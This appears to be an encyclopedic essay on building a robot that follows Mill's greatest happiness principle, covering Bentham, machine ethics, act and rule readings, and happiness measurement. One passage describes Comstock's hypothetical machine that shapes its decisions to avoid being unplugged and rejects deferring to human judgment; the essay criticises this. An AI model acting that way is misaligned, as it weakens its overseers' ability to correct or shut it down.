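# Designing a Robot to Follow Mill's Greatest Happiness Principle

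## Mill's principle and the idea of an ethical machine

The greatest happiness principle is the founding claim of utilitarianism, a family of moral theories on which actions are right or wrong because of their effect on happiness. Its best-known statement comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), who wrote in *Utilitarianism* that "actions are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness", and that they are wrong insofar as they tend to cause unhappiness. He defined happiness as "pleasure, and the absence of pain", and unhappiness as pain and the lack of pleasure. Since at least the 1990s, philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether a designer could make a robot whose choices follow this principle, and a few have sketched such a robot or programmed parts of one.

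Mill counted the happiness of everyone an action affects and gave the agent's own happiness no extra weight. He wanted people to be "as strictly impartial as a disinterested and benevolent spectator" when their own happiness competes with someone else's. He also extended the standard, as far as the nature of things allows, to "the whole sentient creation", which includes animals. He described a happy life as one with few and passing pains and many different pleasures, rather than one of constant rapture, because exalted pleasure lasts only moments or, at most, days.

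People often poorly summarize the principle as "the greatest happiness for the greatest number". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the counterexample of an action that makes most people happier but lowers total happiness because it harms the remaining people more than it benefits the majority.

### Publication, and the debt to Bentham

Mill first published the essay as three articles in *Fraser's Magazine* between October and December 1861. The London firm Parker, Son, and Bourn published it as a book in 1863. A corrected second edition followed in 1864, and Mill kept making small revisions until 1871. The principle appears near the start of the second of five chapters. Most of that chapter is a series of replies to critics. Interpreters still disagree about whether Mill's test applies to single acts, to general rules or to punishing acts.

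Mill took the principle and its name from Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), his father's intellectual mentor and his own. Bentham had already tried to explain how to add up pleasures and pains. In the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he listed seven "dimensions of value" that make a pleasure or pain count for more or less. Four describe the feeling itself as one person has it: its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Two concern what follows it. Fecundity is the chance that further feelings of the same kind will follow, and purity is the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not. The seventh, extent, is the number of people who feel it. A footnote gives a rhyme for memorising the seven dimensions that begins "Intense, long, certain, speedy, fruitful, pure".

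For each person an act affects, the method adds up the value of every pleasure the act seems likely to cause, both at first and later on, and subtracts the value of every pain. The sum of these balances is the good or bad tendency of the act for the whole community.

Bentham thought people already reasoned this way about their own affairs, as when they buy land. The price of an estate depends on how long the buyer will hold it, how sure the buyer is of getting it and how soon. But he noted that nobody prices in the intensity of the pleasure, because that depends on how each person will use the place. This admission is awkward because intensity surely matters most, yet a clerk or a computer could look up only duration, certainty and nearness.

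Mill's father, James Mill, educated him from infancy to carry on this school's work, and he followed the regime until a long mental crisis between 1826 and 1830. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* dates his first important criticisms of Bentham to two essays of 1833 and 1838, in which he rejected the picture of human beings as creatures of narrow self-interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, James Mill came to regard his son as a defector from the cause. That seems harsh, since the son kept the principle and the idea of a total. He changed what was to be totalled, holding that some pleasures are better than others in quality, whatever their amount. This seriously complicates programming the theory, because Bentham's dimensions are all quantities and the quality Mill added is not obviously one.

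### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is the attempt to give machines moral principles of their own. In *Machine Ethics* (2011), a collection that helped define the field, Anderson and Anderson distinguish it from the older practice of writing ethical rules for the people who use machines. They illustrate the difference with vacuum cleaners. A person who pushes an ordinary vacuum cleaner around a room is responsible for whatever it knocks over. But a Roomba steers itself, and an owner who supervised its every turn would lose the benefit of having it.

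Even with simple devices, more can be at stake than a broken vase. Anderson and Anderson describe a promotional video of a robot that did little more than give reminders. It asked a woman whether she had taken her medicine, told her to show it the empty pillbox and then lectured her on the importance of taking her pills, while a relative watched over the internet. Nothing in the video indicated that she knew the relative was watching. The designers presumably thought of all this as a reminder function.

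Utilitarianism was part of machine ethics almost from the start. AAAI (2005), a learned society for artificial intelligence research, published the papers of an early symposium on the field, including a proposal for the Utilibot, a mobile robot "based on utilitarianism".

The field's standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher James Moor, who sorted machines by the role ethics plays in them. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, starts with things that simply have good or bad effects, such as a watch that helps its owner to be on time. An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine whose designers have built ethical considerations, usually about safety, into it. Examples are a cash machine that gives out the right money and an aircraft with an alarm that warns when the ground is too close. An *explicit ethical agent* can take in ethically relevant information about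 many kinds of situation, apply general principles to it and work out what to do when the principles conflict. Anderson and Anderson compare this to a chess program, which represents the position and the legal moves and evaluates those moves against a goal. Moor's last category, *full ethical agents*, is for beings with consciousness and free will, and normal adult humans are the prime examples.

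Moor conceded that the line between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. The distinction is still useful, partly because a machine such as a cash machine has no principle by which to justify its behaviour when someone objects. Susan Leigh Anderson argues that people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can justify what it did by a principle they find reasonable.

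On Mill's view, a robot with no feelings could still act rightly. Mill held that someone who saves a drowning person does right whether the motive is duty or the hope of a reward, because motive bears on the worth of the agent, not on the morality of the action. If Mill is right, a robot that pulls a child from a pond has done the right thing, whether or not it has any inner life.

### Why designers were drawn to utilitarianism

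Utilitarianism is attractive as a basis for an ethical machine because it looks like arithmetic. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, the computer scientist Gips wrote that a robot reasoning this way would have to list the possible actions, evaluate the situation each would cause by the sum of good and bad to persons, and select the action with the greatest good. This procedure is close to a program, and Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson wrote one for a simple version of the theory. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a stronger version of the case, which holds that theories of this type are algorithmic by nature and that a machine would do the sums more reliably than any human.

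Another attraction is impartiality. People favour themselves and their friends without noticing. Mill endorsed a dictum he credited to Bentham, "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one", which a programmer can implement by giving every person's happiness the same weight in the sum.

Finally, the theory yields one answer. A robot with separate duties to be honest, to be kind and to obey its owner will sooner or later meet a case where they collide. Mill argued that moral systems with several independent laws have "no common umpire" to decide between them, whereas a utilitarian can refer every conflict to the same standard. (Two actions can tie for the highest total, in which case either will do.)

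These advantages are real, but they mostly concern the last step. The arithmetic is easy, but somebody must first supply the numbers, and Bentham never explained where those would come from. Somebody must also decide who gets an equal weight, and Gips's list of doubtful cases includes people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and robots. Finally, a single answer is useful only if it is a good one. Despite her work on programming the theory, Susan Leigh Anderson came to reject it as too simple and preferred a set of several duties, with a further principle for settling conflicts among them.

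### One robot and one floor

A small example can introduce the terms a designer needs. A household robot works in a flat where a nurse on night shifts sleeps until noon. Her elderly father is up all morning, walks unsteadily and naps at two. It is nine in the morning and the kitchen floor is dirty. The robot can mop now, mop at two, or leave the floor alone.

The designer first needs a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. For a utilitarian robot, the number measures happiness, and pain counts as negative. As an invented example, suppose a clean floor from nine o'clock gives the father 10 units of happiness, and a clean floor from two o'clock gives him 6. Waking the nurse counts as −8, and a fall on the wet floor counts as −300.

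The robot cannot know which outcome will occur, so it needs probabilities too. The *expected happiness* of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's happiness multiplied by its probability:

expected happiness of action *a* = Σ (probability of outcome *o*, given *a*) × (happiness in *o*)

Suppose the noise at nine has a 50% chance of waking the nurse, and the father has a 1 in 100 chance of slipping if he is up and about, compared with 1 in 1,000 at nap time. Because expected values add, the designer can calculate each effect separately.

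| Action | Clean floor | Waking the nurse | Father's fall | Expected happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mop at nine | 10 | 0.5 × −8 = −4 | 0.01 × −300 = −3 | 3 |
| Mop at two | 6 | 0 | 0.001 × −300 = −0.3 | 5.7 |
| Do not mop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot should wait until two. If the nurse is away for the week, the 4 units for waking her no longer count, so mopping at nine totals 7 and the robot should start at once.

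A designer could work through such cases in advance and store the results as a *policy*, a table or function that gives the action to take in each state. For example, the robot waits when the nurse is asleep and the father is up, and mops when the nurse is away. The robot then only has to recognise the state it is in.

A robot could arguably follow Mill in at least two ways, by calculating on the spot or by looking up the answer. The two designs share a *criterion of rightness*, the standard that makes an action right or wrong whether or not anyone consults it, but differ in their *decision procedure*, the steps an agent goes through to choose an action. In Moor's categories, a robot that carries the utility function and reasons from it is an explicit ethical agent, while one that simply has orders not to mop before noon is an implicit one, even if its designer arrived at the orders by careful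 utilitarian reasoning.

Critics of utilitarianism have often confused its criterion of right action with a procedure for making decisions. They object that nobody can work out all the consequences of every act, for everyone, for all time, but most utilitarians never proposed that anyone should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but the player need not calculate forces before a shot. It also notes that the criterion of a good investment is its total return, yet the best procedure may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about it. Bentham did not expect people to go through his process before every moral judgment.

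*Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes the simplest version of the theory as one that takes maximum good as the criterion of right action and calculation as the everyday method of choosing. That version is more tempting for robots than for people, since robots calculate quickly and have no interests of their own to protect. But speed doesn't correct bad inputs, so a robot that is wrong about how lightly the nurse sleeps will still reach the wrong answer.

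The criterion also leaves open whether actual or expected consequences make an act right. Suppose the robot waits until two, but the father skips his nap and breaks a hip on the wet floor. Some utilitarians judge by actual consequences, so they would say that waiting was wrong, though nobody is to blame. Others would say it was right because they judge by the consequences one could reasonably have expected. A designer can use either standard when reviewing the accident, but at nine o'clock the robot has only probabilities, so it has to decide by expected happiness.

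Almost every figure in the table is open to dispute, and settling such disputes is most of the work of building a utilitarian robot. The designer has to *specify* what the principle requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists eleven distinct claims within classic utilitarianism, and most pairs of them are logically independent, so a designer could accept some and drop others. Someone must also *measure* happiness, to find out whether waking the nurse reduces it by 8 or by 80. The robot must *compute* a choice, on the spot or beforehand, in homes with far more than three options. The designer must *safeguard* the people in the flat against a robot that raises its score without making anyone happier, or that makes one of them miserable to increase total happiness. Finally, someone has to *test* whether the robot meets the specification and whether the nurse and her father are any happier living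 with it.

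## Turning Mill's sentence into a specification

In the kitchen floor example, the robot picked the option with the highest total, worked from expected consequences and counted only the two people in the flat. Mill's sentence does not plainly require any of this. He wrote that actions are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness", and a programmer must replace each loose phrase with something a machine can evaluate.

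### "In proportion"

The phrase leaves open what kind of answer a program should return when it judges an action. It could return a number, which would make rightness a matter of degree. It could return "right" for the best action and "wrong" for all the others, or "right" for any action above some threshold.

Mopping at two scored 5.7 and mopping at nine scored 3. If rightness comes in degrees, both are right, but mopping at two is more right. If only the highest-scoring act is right, mopping at nine is wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Mill's neutral point at actions that neither add to happiness nor reduce it, which makes both times acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines the first two ideas, so the best act is the right one, but the others can be more or less wrong depending on how close they come to it.

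In practice, a robot that treats rightness as a matter of degree will act the same way as one that counts only the best action as right, since it would be strange for a robot to calculate that waiting is more right than mopping and then mop. The two readings differ when someone reviews the robot's record and has to decide whether a second-best action deserves any credit. A robot that accepts any good enough action would behave differently, because it could mop even after calculating that waiting was better, as long as mopping was good enough.

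Scholars disagree about whether Mill was a maximiser. *Mill's Moral Standard* (Eggleston 2017) sets out the evidence. In 1824 Mill mocked people who would let a thousand suffer one degree each to spare one person two degrees, which suggests that he added up suffering across people. But in a letter of about 1847 he called inequality "in itself always an evil", although he was writing about social classes. Some interpreters read him as an ordinary maximiser, while D. G. Brown thinks he had in mind only "common-sense dealing in utilities".

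In an example Eggleston reports, David Levy and Sandra Peart imagine three people whose happiness levels could be either 2, 3 and 4 or 1, 2 and 9. The totals are 9 and 12, so a robot that maximises total happiness would bring about the second outcome. Levy and Peart think Mill would recommend the first, more equal outcome, because two of the three people would prefer it.

A robot built on their view would count votes. It would need to know which state each person prefers but not by how much, so its designer would have much less to measure. Yet the view fits Mill's text badly. He regarded a sacrifice as wasted unless it increases "the sum total of happiness", and here the total would rise, because two people would give up one unit each so that a third could gain five. Voting can also leave the robot with no best action. With three options, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C and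 another C to A.

### Comstock's satisficing machine

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Comstock argues that a machine may eventually need only one duty, to "satisfice expected welfare". To satisfice usually means to take an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. The argument's premises are that human beings have this one overriding duty and that artificial agents have the same duties as human beings. Comstock calls the resulting machine a satisficing hedonistic act utilitarian. It is hedonistic because it treats happiness as the only good, and act utilitarian because it judges each action by its consequences.

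Comstock supports the premise about human duty mostly by saying that the assumptions of rival theories are harder to believe, and admits that a full defence would take more space. One objection is that nobody can put a price on things like friendship, so a man who arrives fifteen minutes late for a friend's wedding cannot make amends by handing over $15. Comstock replies that any attempt to program ethics faces this difficulty, and that patients who dislike rating their pain from 1 to 10 usually manage to do it.

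One objection to the premise that machines have only human duties is that a machine should also defer to human judgment. Comstock rejects that duty because human judgment is prone to prejudice. This reason seems insufficient, since a prejudiced nurse may still be the only person able to notice that the robot has the wrong patient's chart.

Comstock develops the idea by comparing it with EthEl, a robot that Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson designed to remind a patient to take her medicine. EthEl scores each action from −2 to +2 on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. In Comstock's version of the case, a delay is still harmless an hour after a missed dose. At that point, reminding the patient scores (0, 0, −1) and silence scores (0, 0, 2), so EthEl stays silent. As the danger grows, the score for reminding her rises to (2, 2, −1), and EthEl reminds her.

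HedonMed, the machine Comstock imagines as a successor, has no separate duty to respect autonomy. It counts the patient's sense of control as one part of her happiness and overrides her on the rare occasions when her welfare requires it. When it lacks the time or information to finish its calculations, it uses rules of thumb. It also has a decisive reason to hold back any decision so repugnant that its users would unplug it. Comstock presents this as a way for the machine to stay in step with its culture, but its owners should worry about a machine that shapes its answers to avoid being switched off.

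Comstock counts a decision as good enough if it makes some people happier "without costing anyone unhappiness". Many decisions on a busy ward would fail such a demanding test. The test also needs a baseline. Suppose one dose is left, Peter will die without it and Paul is in mild pain. Comstock would give it to Peter, but whether this makes Paul less happy depends on whether his starting point is having the dose or going without. The article ends by giving machines the duty "to produce the greatest good", which means maximising, so a programmer couldn't tell which standard to implement.

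Designers who use reinforcement learning may adopt maximising without deciding to. In this method, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Roff argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) that this has the same logic as hedonistic act utilitarianism, with reward in place of pleasure. Roff is right that the method maximises, but the designer sets the reward, and it need not measure anyone's happiness.

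### "Tend"

Mill's father imagined a doctor who gives a patient a drug that unexpectedly kills them. A care robot could do the same if a factory mislabeled a bottle. As with the father's broken hip, whether the act was right depends on whether actual or expected consequences count.

In everyday English, "tends to" often means "will probably". The Internet Encyclopedia reads Mill this way, which makes expected happiness the standard. J. O. Urmson argued in 1953 that Mill was instead judging acts by the class they belong to, because only a kind of act, not a single act, can have a tendency. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that Bentham applied the word to "every action whatsoever" and equated an act's tendency with the sum of its consequences. Mill learned his utilitarian vocabulary from Bentham, so Urmson's argument from this one word is weak.

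Mill discussed the question directly in 1872, in a letter to the logician John Venn that Eggleston quotes. He agreed with Venn that the right test is the consequences of "the particular action", not what would follow "if every one did the same". But he added that imagining everyone doing it is usually the only way to discover what the particular action does. Venn's example was tax evasion. Nobody can point to the harm one unpaid bill causes, but the harm of a million is obvious, and each bill is responsible for roughly a millionth of it:

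harm of one act ≈ (harm if *N* people did it) ÷ *N*

The division assumes that each unpaid bill adds the same amount of harm. If the treasury can absorb the first thousand unpaid bills without cutting anything, the formula overstates the harm of each of those and understates the harm of the one that closes a clinic. The Internet Encyclopedia objects to a similar argument that Mill made about murder. He supposed that a particular killing would do good on balance, then contradicted this by assigning it a share of the general harm.

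If ten thousand robots run the same program, they will all give the same answer in the same situation, so a programmer who decides for one decides for all of them. The question "what if everyone did the same?" is a thought experiment for a person, but for a robot it is often about what will actually happen. Releasing the software is therefore a particular action with the consequences of a general practice.

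Mill also wrote that the morality of an action "depends entirely upon the intention", meaning what the agent wills to do. This is in a footnote to his example of the drowning man, which is missing from the first book edition of 1863 and which he added in 1864. The *Collected Works* prints the footnote from the 1871 edition, which Crisp (1997), in *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook*, identifies as the last in Mill's lifetime. It records one change of wording, from "if it" in 1864 and 1867 to "when it" in the final text. Since Mill kept the footnote and revised it, it can't be dismissed as something he withdrew.

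Mill was answering a clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies, who described a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape. The tyrant pulls him out to torture him, and Davies asked whether that rescue was morally right. Mill replied that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in his act as well as his motive, because the rescue is only the first step of what he is doing. Ridge (2009), in *Mill's Intentions and Motives*, notes that it is odd for a utilitarian to count intention and ignore motive, since either may affect what happens. *Mill's Puzzling Footnote* (2000) considers several interpretations of the passage.

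It is unclear whether a robot wills anything, but a robot that plans selects a sequence of steps to reach an outcome, and a designer can inspect both. The tyrant case suggests that the robot should score whole plans, because a robot that scored only its next step would give full marks for pulling the enemy out of the sea. If the robot just looks up actions in a table, it has no plan to inspect, and the only intention belongs to the person who wrote the table.

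Expected happiness is a better guide to choosing than intention, however, because it includes side effects. A robot that mops at nine intends to clean the floor and merely foresees waking the nurse. If only its intention counted, the calculation would leave out her lost sleep. The robot's plan is more useful afterwards, when an investigator wants to distinguish a bad intention from bad luck.

### Whose happiness?

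A robot that adds up happiness needs a list of whose happiness to add and a weight for each entry:

score of action *a* = Σ (weight of individual *i*) × (expected happiness of *i*, given *a*)

Mill would list everyone affected and weight them equally, but customers may want something else. Comstock writes that a medical robot should always put its own patient first, and later that it should weigh each person's happiness equally. These rules conflict when a stranger needs the medicine more than the patient does. Roff points out that equal weights cannot account for the special duties people think they owe to their children or spouses.

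Mill held that most people, most of the time, need only consider the few individuals involved and make sure that they are violating nobody else's rights. Only those whose actions affect society at large, whom he put at one person in a thousand, need regularly consider the public good. A robot mopping a floor is an ordinary case, so its list of people to consider might be the household, any visitors and the neighbours downstairs. The company that sells a million robots clearly affects society at large, so by Mill's standard it needs to consider the public good regularly.

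A designer can easily leave future people off the list because they can't object now. A robot that saves ten minutes by pouring solvent down the drain may harm people who drink the water in thirty years. Mill wanted happiness secured to "all mankind" and mentioned no discount for happiness that comes later. Bentham included nearness in time among his seven dimensions of pleasure, so a designer who copied them might build in a discount by accident.

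Mill also counted the happiness of animals, but he didn't say how to weigh a cat's fear of the robot against its owner's pleasure in a clean floor. The designer has to choose a weight for the cat's fear, and leaving the cat out sets that weight to zero.

The designer must also decide whether to add happiness up or average it. For a fixed group, the total and the average rank actions the same way. The rankings can differ when an action changes how many people exist, as advice on fertility treatment might. If two people each have a happiness of 6, the total is 12 and the average is 6. If a third person comes into existence with a happiness of 3, the total rises to 15 and the average falls to 5. Mill's phrase "the greatest amount of happiness altogether" favours the total, although he was not discussing population.

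### Act, rule and sanction readings

Interpreters also disagree about what the calculation is supposed to judge. Mill can be read as assessing each act, the rules that permit it, or the punishment of it. Writing EH for expected happiness, a programmer could express these readings, along with Comstock's test, as follows:

```
act(a):       EH(a) >= EH(b) for every available action b
satisfice(a): a makes someone happier and nobody less happy
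rule(a):      code C permits a, where C is the code whose
              general acceptance gives the highest EH
sanction(a):  EH(not punishing a) >= EH(punishing a)
```

**Act utilitarianism.** The famous sentence is the best evidence for this reading, since it mentions actions but not rules. The letter to Venn also supports it. Eggleston also cites an 1837 review in which Mill and George Grote wrote that someone who wilfully ignores unusual circumstances, and so causes needless harm, cannot escape responsibility by "pleading that he had the general rule in his favour". Defenders of this reading include Crisp and David Brink.

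The main difficulty is that Mill believed some good acts go beyond duty. In an 1865 essay he wrote of a degree of altruism that is "not obligatory, but meritorious". Act utilitarianism rules this out, since it implies that a woman who volunteers at a nursing home for twenty hours a week acts wrongly if she could have done more good in twenty-five.

**Rule utilitarianism.** A few pages after the famous sentence, Mill defined the standard of morality as "the rules and precepts for human conduct" whose observance would give everyone the happiest possible existence. He also wrote that people are obliged to refrain from some acts that might do good in the particular case, because such acts belong to a class which, "if practised generally, would be generally injurious".

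Urmson, Richard Brandt and Alan Fuchs take Mill to mean the ideal rules, whether or not anyone follows them yet. Eggleston and Dale Miller have defended a version that uses a society's existing rules, so long as they promote happiness. J. J. C. Smart objected to all such theories, calling it "superstitious rule-worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good.

To reconcile the evidence, the Internet Encyclopedia reads Mill as an act utilitarian about what is objectively best and a rule utilitarian about what people are obliged to do. On this reading, assassinating a man who brings misery to everyone around him is objectively right but morally forbidden. Mill granted that the traceable consequences of such a killing would be good, but held that people must not do it because nobody's life would be safe under a rule that allowed it.

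Much depends on Mill's remark that people need appeal to the first principle "only in these cases of conflict between secondary principles" (everyday moral rules such as honesty). An act utilitarian should be willing to appeal to the first principle whenever the facts are clear, so the Internet Encyclopedia counts the remark as support for a rule-based reading of Mill. The Stanford Encyclopedia reads him as also willing to set a rule aside when following it would clearly do worse. This is plausible because Mill accepts exceptions to rules, but it requires taking his "only" rather loosely.

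**Sanction utilitarianism.** In his last chapter, Mill wrote that people call an act wrong only if they think the person "ought to be punished in some way or other", whether by law, by public opinion or by conscience. He called this the real difference between morality and "simple expediency". Eggleston lists John Skorupski and Fred Berger among those who find a theory of this kind in Mill, as well as Crisp and Brink, so the same scholar can see more than one theory in the text. David Lyons and others prefer a version in which the punishment is for breaking a rule.

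This reading leaves room for generosity beyond duty, since punishing people for doing only enough good would rarely help anyone. But the Stanford Encyclopedia identifies a logical problem, which programmers will recognise as infinite recursion. Punishing is itself an act, so to determine whether it is right, the program must check whether to punish those who fail to punish, and so on for ever. The definition above avoids this recursion by judging punishment directly by its expected happiness, but then it applies one standard to punishing and another to everything else.

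### A comforting lie

Suppose the nurse's father is dangerously ill with pneumonia, and his brother died yesterday. The nurse asks the robot to tell her father, if he asks, that his brother is well. He does ask. The robot can lie, tell him the truth, or put him off by saying that his daughter will be home this evening and offering to read to him.

The figures are again invented. The lie gives the father 20 units of comfort, with a 30% chance that he later finds out and loses 30. Telling him now causes 10 units of grief, with a 5% chance of a setback worth −200. Putting him off makes him happier by 2. For the effect on trust, the designer uses the method from the letter to Venn. If ten thousand robots told such lies, patients elsewhere would lose 50,000 units of happiness because they could no longer rely on what robots say, so each lie accounts for a loss of 5.

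| Answer | Father | Other patients | Expected happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 20 + 0.3 × −30 = 11 | −5 | 6 |
| Tell him | −10 + 0.05 × −200 = −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Put him off | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The act utilitarian robot lies because lying has the highest score, 6. A robot using Comstock's test puts off answering the father, since lying would leave other patients worse off and telling the truth would leave him worse off.

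The rule utilitarian robot's answer depends on the code. Mill discussed nearly the same case. He allowed a lie to keep bad news from "a person dangerously ill", provided that denial was the only way to withhold it, and he wanted the limits of the exception defined. Suppose general acceptance of that rule would do the most good. The code then forbids the lie, because the robot can withhold the news by offering to read. The code permits both other answers, so the robot needs a further step to choose between them. If it chooses the one with the higher expected happiness, it offers to read.

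On the sanction reading, the designer has to ask whether punishing the lie would do more good than harm. A robot presumably feels no reproaches of conscience, so the punishment would have to fall on people, such as the nurse who made the request or the company that allowed it. If a reprimand would cause 8 units of distress and prevent only 3 units of harm from other lies, the lie is not wrong. If punishing an honest or an evasive answer would not do more good than harm either, all three answers are permitted, including the one that scores −20. This may be a reasonable way to decide whom to hold liable, but it gives the robot almost no guidance about what to say.

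If the father adds that he will take any evasion to mean his brother is dead, putting him off has the same effect as telling him, and also scores −20. The act utilitarian robot still lies. Mill's exception now applies, so the rule utilitarian robot may lie too, and will if it picks the best permitted answer. No answer passes Comstock's test, but a robot using that test can also lie if it falls back on rules that include Mill's exception. The sanction reading still permits the lie. The robot most likely to tell the father that his brother is dead is one that follows rules actually in force, if those rules include a useful ban on all lying to patients.

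In the original case, the act and rule utilitarian robots disagree because of a margin of 4 units. If each lie harmed other patients by 10 units instead of 5, lying would score 1 and both robots would put the father off. Whether they disagree therefore depends on how much one lie damages trust, which is a number the designer made up.

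## Measuring happiness in numbers a robot can use

The designer made up the figures for the comforting lie, but a working robot would have to get them from the people it serves. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed how computer scientists have put ethical principles into software. They found that a designer needs a definition of welfare to know what a principle is meant to achieve. One of their examples is a smart home that has to decide when to put the heating on for several people. Even this ordinary decision requires comparing one person's comfort with another's.

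### Which quantity to measure

The most literal approach is to measure how people feel from moment to moment. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a hedonimeter, "a psychophysical machine, continually registering the height of pleasure experienced by an individual". The machine would draw a curve of pleasure over time, and the area between the curve and the zero line would be the person's happiness for the period recorded. Edgeworth's unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He assumed that all such increases are equal, whoever feels them, and admitted that nobody could prove it.

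A century later, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out when the area under the curve is the right total. Write *u(t)* for how good or bad a person feels at time *t*, with zero for a moment that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Then:

total happiness from time 0 to time *T* = ∫ *u(t)* d*t*, taken from 0 to *T*

The formula follows from three conditions. Adding neutral time to an experience leaves its total unchanged. Making any moment better never lowers the total. And if two experiences both improve by the same amount for the same length of time, the better one stays better. The last condition makes sense only if the ratings have equal intervals. If they only rank feelings, the total can still be an integral, but the robot must first convert each rating with a function it doesn't have.

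Memory largely ignores how long an experience lasted, which is a problem for the simpler method of asking people about it afterwards. In one experiment, 32 people went through two trials. In one, they held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When asked which trial they would repeat, 69% picked the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some more. Kahneman and colleagues explain this with a peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its last. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them, and those patients remembered the procedure as less bad than the others did.

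Suppose a robot helps the nurse's father with exercises that hurt at level 6 for ten minutes. It can stop there or add five minutes of stretching that hurts at level 2. The total pain is 60 for the short session and 70 for the long one, but the peak-end averages are 6 and 4, so he will probably remember the long session as less unpleasant. A robot that learned only from his ratings at the end would keep adding mild pain. The extra pain might be justified if the better memory brings him back to his exercises tomorrow, which was the hope behind the colonoscopy trial, but the robot should weigh that benefit against the pain it adds.

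The integral also treats each stretch of time as complete in itself. *Back to Kahneman* argues that such self-contained experiences may be hard to find. A quiet afternoon feels different after a funeral. Kahneman and colleagues deal with this by requiring the afternoon's ratings to include the funeral's effect. That works when the ratings have already been recorded, but a robot choosing what to do next has to predict them, so it needs information about the funeral.

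Feelings depend on expectations too. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treat a learning program's reward as mere pleasure and define its happiness as the difference between how things turn out and what it expected:

happiness = reward now + discounted value of the future as it now looks − value expected beforehand

They illustrate this with an air passenger who gets a free drink just as the crew announces that the engines have failed. She enjoys the drink but is unhappy. The definition fits people only moderately well. In data from a smartphone gambling game, its average correlation with the happiness players reported was 0.56, while a simple running total of rewards did slightly better at 0.59. The definition also implies that anyone who knows their world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, which seems wrong for people with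 settled and pleasant lives.

Governments mostly measure life satisfaction, by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, from 0 to 10. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) reports that almost 90% of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now ask this question. Economists call one point on this scale, for one person for one year, a WELLBY (wellbeing-adjusted life year). A policy that raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.2 points for two years produces 400 WELLBYs. The British Treasury values each at about £13,000 in 2019 prices.

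Life satisfaction scores are a reasonable way to compare policies, but they are too coarse for a household robot. A clean kitchen floor won't raise anyone's score from 7 to 8. The scores also measure a judgement rather than a feeling, and a proud man in pain may still judge that his life has gone well. Weighing a longer life against a better one also requires knowing the score at which living is no better than not existing. Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues, in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, found very little evidence about where that point lies.

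A robot could instead try to satisfy people's preferences, which it can partly observe in their choices. Caspar Oesterheld, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, recommends this for machines because it seems impossible to define pleasure for every kind of agent without referring to what the agent prefers. Oesterheld adds that this approach answers the common objection that an ethical machine might create a world nobody wants, since a machine that satisfies preferences will not create such a world. It could still create a world that most people want and a few dread.

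Satisfying a preference may also fail to make anyone happier. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives electric shocks. He never remembers the shocks, so every morning he has no preference between them. A robot that went only by his choices would have no reason to unplug the faulty toaster.

Bodily health is the easiest of these quantities to sense, and the Utilibot proposal relied on it, but healthy people can be miserable.

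The integral of feeling over time is the closest of these quantities to happiness in Mill's sense, although it leaves out his distinction between higher and lower pleasures. The others are still useful as evidence. If the father's momentary ratings are high but his life satisfaction falls every month, the robot is probably missing something.

### Why adding needs more than a ranking

A robot that serves one person and knows exactly what each action will lead to needs only a ranking of outcomes. To add up several people's happiness, it needs a scale that meets two conditions, which Plant (2024) sets out in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*. *Linearity* means that every step on the scale stands for the same change in feeling, so going from 2 to 3 is as big an improvement as going from 6 to 7. *Comparability* means that one person's 7 stands for the same level of happiness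 as another's.

Suppose that two people would rate the result of one action 5 and 5, and the result of another 3 and 6.5.

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5 and 5 | 3 and 6.5 |
| Sum | 10 | 9.5 |
| Sum of squares | 25 + 25 = 50 | 9 + 42.25 = 51.25 |

The first action gives both people a rating of 5, and the second gives one person 6.5 and the other 3. The first has the higher total, but the second comes out ahead if the robot squares every rating before adding. Squaring keeps the ratings in the same order, so a higher number still means a happier person, but it stretches the top of the scale. One person's rise from 5 to 6.5 now counts for 17.25, which outweighs the other's fall from 5 to 3, which counts for 16. If ratings only rank feelings, the squared numbers are as valid as the originals, and the robot has no basis for choosing between the two actions.

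In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) made this a general objection to happiness research. Surveys often offer only a few ordered answers, such as "very", "pretty" or "not too" happy. A researcher can show that one group is happier on average, however the answers are spaced, only if that group is ahead at every level of the scale. In large samples this almost never happens, so some respacing will reverse the result. Bond and Lang tested nine prominent areas of research, and all failed. For example, they show that whether men have become happier relative to women depends on whether happiness follows a bell curve or a lopsided curve with a long tail of very happy people.

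### How uneven are real scales?

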